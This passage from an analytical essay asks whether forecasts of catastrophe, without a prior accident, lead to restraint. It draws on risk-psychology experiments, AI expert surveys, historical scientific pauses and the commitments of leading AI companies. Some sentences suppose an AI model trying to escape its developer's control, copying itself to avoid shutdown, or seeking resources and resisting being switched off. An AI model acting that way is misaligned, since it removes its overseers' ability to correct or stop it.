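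Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which players contributed more when they knew that a dangerous threshold existed, even if its location was uncertain, than when there was no threshold. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it is not enough, and countries need penalties such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone layer.

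### Reading about a danger and living with it

Psychologists have directly compared learning from experience with learning from forecasts, and their results suggest that experience does not always teach more caution. People who think that AI companies need a real accident often assume that experience teaches more caution than a forecast can.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two gambles. Half read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making one choice for real money.

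In one choice, which resembles a decision about safety, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 64 per cent chose it, compared with 28 per cent of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

The students who learned from experience typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total before choosing, and a rare outcome may not appear in so few tries. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, about 390 will see the disaster at most once. Across the six choices in the experiment, 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

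*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) again found this difference between described and experienced risks in an analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the difference remained even when people had seen rare events about as often as their probabilities implied.

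A long period without accidents is also a kind of experience. Suppose, for illustration, that each new AI model carries a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A developer that released 12 models would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. Its staff might then feel that experience had shown releases to be safe, even though 12 releases without a disaster are weak evidence of that.

Weber (2006) gives the example of childhood vaccination in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, and some decide against it. A doctor knows the same figure but also remembers thousands of children who had no reaction, and strongly recommends the vaccine. Here the doctor's experience leads to the right decision, but such experience could mislead someone if the rare event were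 bad enough to justify avoiding it.

Experience has the opposite effect once the rare event happens. People give extra weight to recent events, so according to Weber they worry too little about a rare danger most of the time and too much just after it occurs. This would help to explain why accidents influence people so strongly, and why the oil industry forgot the promise it made after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. After a founding disaster, people may have to create an institution such as INPO before their fear fades.

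A written forecast doesn't always make people cautious. In laboratory experiments, people who read about a rare event tend to give it more weight than its probability warrants, but many people who live on flood plains ignore the risk and don't buy even subsidised insurance. Weber argues that people act on a danger when it frightens them, and that statistics about a distant, abstract harm seldom frighten them. Earlier research found that people fear a hazard most when it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. AI catastrophe fits that description well, but it is also abstract, and most people have never seen anything like it.

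Even people who become worried may not do enough. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which someone takes one step against a danger, feels better and stops. Farmers who were concerned about climate change in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one of these, and the one they chose was not necessarily the most effective. A company's leaders could likewise stop after publishing a safety framework, if it relieves the anxiety that might otherwise have led them to make a larger sacrifice.

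### Near misses that people count as successes

Writers on AI often hope for a "warning shot", a near miss that frightens developers into being careful. Psychological research on near misses gives some reason to doubt that one would have this effect.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but struggle to learn from near misses, where only luck prevented a failure. Managers count the near miss as a success and feel safer. In one experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a storm. Everyone saw the same data on failures and the same odds of failure, but one group also read about near misses in which earlier storms had done no damage. That group was more willing to drive on because the extra information made the danger feel smaller.

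How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between a disaster that did not occur and one that almost happened. People who see a hurricane that missed their house as a disaster that did not occur become less likely to protect themselves from the next one. If something draws their attention to how close it came, such as a tree that fell just beside the house, they become more likely to protect themselves. The researchers found the same pattern with household evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water drilling, and among people with differing amounts of real expertise.

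The nuclear industry's response to Davis-Besse looks like an example, since neither the manufacturer nor the regulator treated the event as a near-meltdown. The same could happen in AI. If a model tried to escape its developer's control and an engineer stopped it, two companies could read the same report and disagree, one concluding that the safeguards had worked and the other that they had nearly failed.

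### What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

A forecast can only restrain people who believe it, and surveys give some idea of how many do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject so far. The survey ran in late 2023 and drew responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, roughly 15 per cent of those invited.

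One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, even though an outcome cannot be more likely from one particular cause than from any cause. The difference shows that people's estimates are not firm, and that a few words of explanation can double the median answer.

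The median estimate for an extremely bad long-run outcome was also 5 per cent in similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, so the typical researcher's estimate hardly changed while AI improved enormously. Five per cent is an alarming chance of extinction, but it is lower than the lowest risk in Milinski's game, and no group facing that risk paid enough to be safe. Those students had to give up half of their money, though, and a cheaper precaution might have been worth taking.

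A smaller survey suggests that some of the disagreement reflects unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

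Trained forecasters are more sceptical about AI catastrophe than AI experts are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research organisation, ran a tournament with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. The participants debated one another for months, with prizes for being persuasive, but hardly changed their minds.

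The superforecasters did poorly on AI despite their strong records. The institute checked the tournament's shorter-term predictions in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the experts had come closer. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems achieved one in July 2025. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term, so the results don't show which group is right about extinction.

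For another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when the researchers arranged for the test, they found that a model available in 2025 already had. The experts also thought that safeguards, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and stronger protections on AI models, could bring the risk back down to about 0.4 per cent.

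A forecast of this kind is far more useful to a company than a general probability of doom, because it connects a measurable capability to a harm and the harm to a remedy. But the experts expected AI to reach that capability years later than it did, so a developer that relied on them would have thought it had much more time to prepare.

The public is uneasy about AI, but its answers are harder to compare with the experts' because pollsters usually ask about concern instead of probability. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race, and in mid-2025 it found 43 per cent. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the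 country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts. Pew's question covered everything from jobs to elections, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about catastrophe in particular.

### Why sceptics and worried experts fail to agree

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring people closer together on AI risk, as it should if they disagreed mainly because they had not heard one another's arguments. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks, the participants read material, talked and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024).

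The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. By the end, each side could explain the other's position reasonably well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

The two groups also disagreed little about the next few years. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between them. The best candidate was an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but participants expected, on average, that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. They differed more about how the world works. The sceptics thought that drastic change usually takes a long time and that people would respond to problems as they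 appeared. The worried group expected powerful AI to arrive sooner and leave less time to respond. The two sides were much closer on a broader question about very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40 per cent.

Twenty-two people chosen for their disagreement cannot represent all experts, and they answered before several years of rapid progress. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a good forecast will create common knowledge as an accident does. Utility executives in 1979 could see that a reactor in Pennsylvania had melted even if they disagreed about how the world works, whereas two AI developers could study the same test results and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

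### Whether warnings of extinction change people's minds

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Weber's paper gives a reason to expect this, since people seem to have what she calls a "finite pool of worry". When Argentine farmers received a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

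Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

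A warning of an AI catastrophe can increase concern, at least briefly, without reducing concern about other things. The experiments measured opinions just after people read headlines, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it would lead anyone to vote differently or pay more for a safer product.

### From students and survey respondents to companies

Most of the players in these games were students, and none stood to lose more than a few tens of euros or dollars. Companies differ from them in ways that could make restraint either easier or harder. A frontier developer employs people who can do the calculations, and Weber expects people with scientific training to rely more on statistics and less on gut feeling than the general public does. There are also few leading developers, so a company that breaks a promise this year has to deal with the same rivals next year, whereas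 Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for real only once.

The games leave out competition. Students who contributed generously did not lose customers to those who contributed nothing, and no player could win the whole market by contributing least. AI developers in a race could lose business to rivals by holding back, so the games probably make cooperation look easier than it would be. The games also fixed in advance how much money players had to contribute to be safe, whereas a developer has to guess how long a delay would need to be and whether it would help at all.

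The near-miss results may apply more directly to companies, since they held for people with real experience of the hazards. But those people were also making hypothetical decisions, and a real manager has colleagues, lawyers and regulators who might notice what the manager misses.

Survey answers are even further from decisions. Respondents give up nothing whether they answer 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward accurate forecasters. Someone can sincerely put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent and still build AI models, perhaps because they believe a more careless rival would build them anyway.

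## Restraint adopted before any accident in biology and physics

Scientists have several times stopped or changed their work because of a danger that nobody had yet seen. The best-known example began in 1974, when molecular biologists agreed to postpone certain genetic experiments. Physicists had tried something similar with nuclear fission in 1939. More recently, companies that sell synthetic DNA and biologists interested in mirror-image life have also held back before any disaster occurred.

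### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, by joining bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

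SV40 was already some cause for worry, because millions of people had received the virus in contaminated early polio vaccines. Experts who met in 1973 found no sign that it had given those people cancer. The contamination was arguably a near miss, but the danger Pollack had in mind, a new and harmful organism escaping from a laboratory, was still only a forecast.

By the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. The resulting letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to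 make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Boyer and Cohen, who were best placed to use the new technique, were among the 11 signatories who promised to wait. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

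Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause or threatened to punish anyone who broke it. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists everywhere observed it, but both had helped to organise the response to the danger. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, also knew of no violations. At least one scientist, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, stopped experiments that were already under way, as he had promised in a memorandum to hundreds of colleagues.

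However, a secret breach could have escaped notice, and biologists did not always keep such promises. In the early 1970s, NIH began sharing potentially hazardous viruses with outside researchers who signed an agreement about them. Fredrickson notes that a number of these researchers failed to honour it.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The pause lasted a little over seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to resume work without the detailed restrictions that one group of experts proposed. An activist group called Science for the People wanted the pause to continue until the public had more say, but the conference did not formally discuss its letter.

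On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents and that government agencies might take over making the rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement.

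The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they entered through air locks, showered on leaving and treated all waste. The statement still ruled out some experiments for the time being, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins. It also called for starting with stricter standards, which scientists could change as they learned more.

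The meeting also promoted biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria and viruses that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. This resembles the inexpensive repair in the simple model of restraint, because it was expected to remove much of the risk without stopping the research.

Within about a day, an NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

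According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines at first bound only research that NIH paid for, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to follow them. NIH had considerable power over university scientists because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. Over several years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

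Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the guidelines. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich apparently misunderstood the rules at first, and later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with certified material. The laboratory's leaders announced the success in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when a reporter for *Science* wrote about it in September. The other violation was deliberate: Martin Cline, a physician at another University of California campus, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980. Cline lost several grants and resigned as a department head, though his more serious offence was breaking the rules on human experiments.

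By then the fear had begun to fade. At a meeting in 1977, experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH first substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments no longer fell under any regulation, and that scientists had done millions of them without any documented hazard to public health.

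### Two readings of Asilomar

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, describes the Asilomar meeting's reputation as a model of scientific self-regulation as "near-mythic". There are good reasons to admire it. The biologists had no casualties to point to, yet they persuaded a competitive international field to stop some of its most exciting work and then accept rules that slowed it for several years. They also created common knowledge without an accident, since any biologist could read the 1974 letter in *Science* or *Nature* and everyone in the hall at Asilomar could see how many hands went up. Berg and Singer believe that this early caution helped scientists avoid restrictive national laws and made officials willing to relax the guidelines later. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, also considers the pause a success.

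A less flattering reading is that the scientists gave up very little. They deferred two types of experiment and carried on with the rest of molecular biology. They could expect the pause to be short, because the letter that began it also called for an international meeting early the following year. A scientist who waited risked losing a discovery only to someone who wasn't keeping to the pause.

The pause also did not stop people from preparing to profit from the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, while the pause was in force, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Boyer's efforts to commercialise the methods led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi argues that the commercial races that followed, including the one in which Ullrich broke the guidelines, provide little evidence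 that anyone was effectively controlling the technology.

The less flattering reading fits the pause itself, which was a small sacrifice, like the ten-cent chips that players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments readily gave up. The guidelines better support the admirers' view because they lasted longer and demanded more. Some researchers had to persuade their universities to pay for new secure laboratories, and others had to wait for officials to certify their materials. But by then NIH could cut off a scientist's funding. A forecast was enough to start self-regulation in this field, and a powerful funder then helped sustain it.

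This explanation works less well for companies that followed the guidelines without depending on NIH. They may have wanted to discourage Congress from passing a law, as Canadian chemical producers did before they adopted Responsible Care. Clear rules could also be good for business. Scheffler (2025) found that local rules on recombinant DNA around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry to operate rather than hindering it.

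### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

The biologists' pause had few precedents. *Doomsday*, a Time article about the controversy, compares the pause with an episode in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

In early 1939, scientists had just discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, they could split other nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. That February, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest keeping such results private. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their own measurements. But Joliot-Curie's group reported the extra neutrons in *Nature* in March, and in April it estimated that each split released between three and four. Joliot-Curie told the Americans that their proposal was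 reasonable but had come too late, because the American press had already reported related work. Szilard and Fermi then published too. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

The physicists had a frightening forecast, and only a few laboratories needed to cooperate. But a laboratory that withheld its results could lose credit for one of the most important discoveries in physics, and nobody could stop a group that decided to publish. A single refusal was enough to end the arrangement, because the others gained nothing by concealing results that Germany could already read.

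American physicists had more success in 1940, after the war in Europe had begun. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the editors of scientific journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask for a delay in publication. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could still get credit and lost less by keeping their results secret. The arrangement also gave editors a way to enforce secrecy. By then, however, the basic facts about fission were public.

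### Companies that screen orders for DNA

The behaviour of companies that make DNA to order is more relevant to AI developers than that of physicists and university biologists, because the companies compete for customers rather than mainly for discoveries. A scientist can send one of these companies a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. The worry is that someone could order the genes of a dangerous virus and assemble the virus from them.

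Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to make it harder to order DNA that could be used to cause harm. Its members compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous microbes and toxins, check who the customer is, and investigate or refuse suspicious orders. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes commercially. The US government published its own screening guidance in 2010, but that was voluntary too.

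No attack with mail-order DNA had occurred when the companies began to cooperate, but two demonstrations that hurt no one had made the forecast easier to believe. Researchers built a working poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002, and a *Guardian* journalist bought a short piece of smallpox DNA in 2006.

This case shows that commercial rivals can agree on a precaution without a founding disaster. But the precaution is fairly cheap, because computers can do most of the checking and almost all customers have legitimate purposes, so companies lose few orders. The consortium cannot compel other firms to join, and a refused customer can try a supplier that does not screen. Firms that screen every order must also pay for staff and software that a careless competitor can do without, which matters more as the price of DNA falls.

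### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things generally use only one. Chemists can already make some of the missing forms. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules, and immune systems, viruses and predators might be unable to recognise or attack it. The United Nations University describes the risk from individual mirror molecules as low and the risk from mirror organisms that can reproduce as extraordinarily high.

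In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria and called for rules to prevent it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had tried to create mirror bacteria, now agree that nobody should. ZME Science reports that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota has halted her research on mirror cells.

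The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several funders in the United States will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told researchers to avoid work that would make it possible. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* describes a meeting of some 300 people from six continents at Asilomar in February 2025, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference there. A statement signed at the meeting opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

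One scientist disputed the forecast, telling the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the original analysis said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. Scientists also have to decide where to stop. Mirror molecules are useful in research, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that some of the steps beyond them, such as making a complete mirror genome, could lead towards a living organism. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that suppliers of critical materials screen their customers, much as gene-synthesis companies do.

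The mirror-life warning shows how quickly a specific forecast can win support, even among people whose work it threatens. It is a much weaker test of whether they would accept a large sacrifice, because mirror bacteria have few expected benefits and experts cited by BBC Science Focus thought that making them would take another 10 to 30 years. Continued restraint after the work became easy, or after somebody found a profitable use for it, would be a better test.

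### How frontier AI compares

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI, taking costly restraint, such as delaying a model, as the equivalent step.

| Case | Who had to hold back | What they gave up | Who could enforce it | How long it had to last | Commercial rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists in many countries | Some experiments, then time and money for containment | Nobody during the pause; NIH and other funders afterwards | Seven months, then several years of adjustable rules | Few in 1974, more from 1976 |
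| Fission results | A few laboratories | Credit for major discoveries | Nobody in 1939; journal editors from 1940 | As long as Germany might benefit | None, but an expected war |
| Gene synthesis | Five companies at first | Screening costs and a few orders | Nobody outside the consortium's own membership | Indefinitely | Yes |
| Mirror life | A small research field | A distant goal with few expected uses | Research funders | Until someone shows it is safe | Hardly any |
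| Frontier AI | About a dozen companies | Revenue, computing power or a lead | No common funder | Until safety work catches up | Yes, with very large sums at stake |

Four cases cannot show how often a forecast leads to restraint, since nobody has a full list of the warnings that researchers ignored. The cases also differ in too many ways to tell how much each condition mattered. They do not show that restraint prevented a disaster, either. The feared recombinant organisms never appeared, even after scientists relaxed the rules, so the original danger may have been very small.

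Biologists held back in 1974 without an accident to prompt them, so an accident is not always necessary for restraint. Having only a few participants is not enough to secure it, as the physicists' experience in 1939 showed. Restraint on one occasion also does not guarantee that a field's members will hold back the next time. Vermeer describes how scientists called for a moratorium on heritable changes to human embryos after the arrival of CRISPR, a precise gene-editing method. In 2018 a scientist in China nevertheless announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it. A Chinese court later sentenced the scientist to three years in prison.

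Frontier AI also has few participants, which should make agreement easier, although the same was true of fission. Like the gene-synthesis companies, AI developers have commercial rivals and would need to keep up their precautions indefinitely. But those companies can screen orders and still sell DNA to nearly everyone. None of the four groups had to give up a large, immediate source of income for an unknown period while rivals were free to take it.

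AI developers also have no equivalent of NIH, and a company's investors may reward it for moving faster. Control over equipment might be a substitute. Vermeer finds that effective systems for governing technology usually focus on physical things, which are easier to monitor than knowledge. The most capable AI models require large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that controlled access to those chips could have some of the power over developers that NIH had over biologists.

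## Founding missions, the 2023 extinction statement and the Frontier Model Forum

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worried about catastrophe before their companies had products to sell. They addressed that worry in sale terms, charters and company structures, which are the earliest evidence of what AI developers did because they anticipated a catastrophe.

### DeepMind's terms of sale

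Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to press reports at the time, Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Hassabis later said Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work. In 2019 the magazine *1843* described a further contract that would put an ethics board in control of any AGI DeepMind built.

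DeepMind's founders made an unusual request when they asked a buyer to give up control of the most valuable thing they hoped to make. But only Google and DeepMind could enforce the terms of the sale, and Google now owned DeepMind. Google never published the names of the board's members. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped a company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis still runs the merged unit and warns about the danger. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

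### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If so, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. They said they would work for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

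Fear of a catastrophe therefore helped create another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, more competitors usually mean less safety.

OpenAI tried to address this problem in its 2018 Charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the promise would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

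In the racing model, a team willing to do this would have no enmity and so no reason to skimp on safety. Keeping the promise would also have been a great sacrifice for OpenAI, which would have had to give up just as the prize came within reach. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it had an obvious interest in deciding that the rival was not. The rival could not have enforced the promise.

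In OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman cited the clause as part of an attempt to give the company good incentives. The attempt also included a cap on investors' returns, meant to give OpenAI less reason to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to enforce the mission, and used it in November 2023 to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board also reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. Although the dispute was not about the Charter's promise, it suggests that the board would have found it hard to make OpenAI stop competing if staff and investors objected.

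*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) explains that the safety staff below the board were not independent either. The chief executive appointed the group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, and the board depended on that group for information about what the chief executive was doing. Caputo proposed protecting the group's members from dismissal and giving them a budget that did not depend on the company's growth.

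In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise to assist a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. But OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June. The nearest equivalent in the new principles is much weaker. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The principles do not specify what would start such a period or who would decide when it ended.

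Some critics give more weight to a change in the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. Gioino (2026) points out in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely". Willison (2026) dates the deletion in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* to the 2024 filing, which reduced the mission to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already defined the mission in almost the same sentence, also without "safely". The missing promise is better evidence of a change than the missing word, because only the promise would have required OpenAI to do anything.

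### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They planned to build advanced AI themselves, without promising to step aside for anyone else, and to influence how other companies built it. Dario Amodei calls this approach a "race to the top", in which competition pushes developers to match each other's safety practices.

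Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this should work. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, and other companies can adopt them. Good practices attract talented staff, so rivals copy those practices to compete for the same people. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

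The race to the top plausibly works for published techniques, since a company that copies one gets a safer product and loses little. It seems least likely to spread delays, unless customers or employees care enough to punish companies that refuse to delay.

Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence over its competitors when it leads the field, but that leading speeds the field up. The company has resolved this tension differently at different times. In the spring of 2022 it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a huge lead in public attention. Anthropic had given up a large advantage without an accident to prompt it, though it could not have known how large. By the spring of 2023, it was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025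 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch. By April 2026 Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, as much as OpenAI, according to Desmarais.

Anthropic's founders gave outsiders some power over the company. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can gradually acquire the right to choose a majority of those directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and neither the trust nor anyone else can make competitors join a race to the top. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a central safety guarantee, and Thomas quotes its explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

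### Two public appeals in 2023

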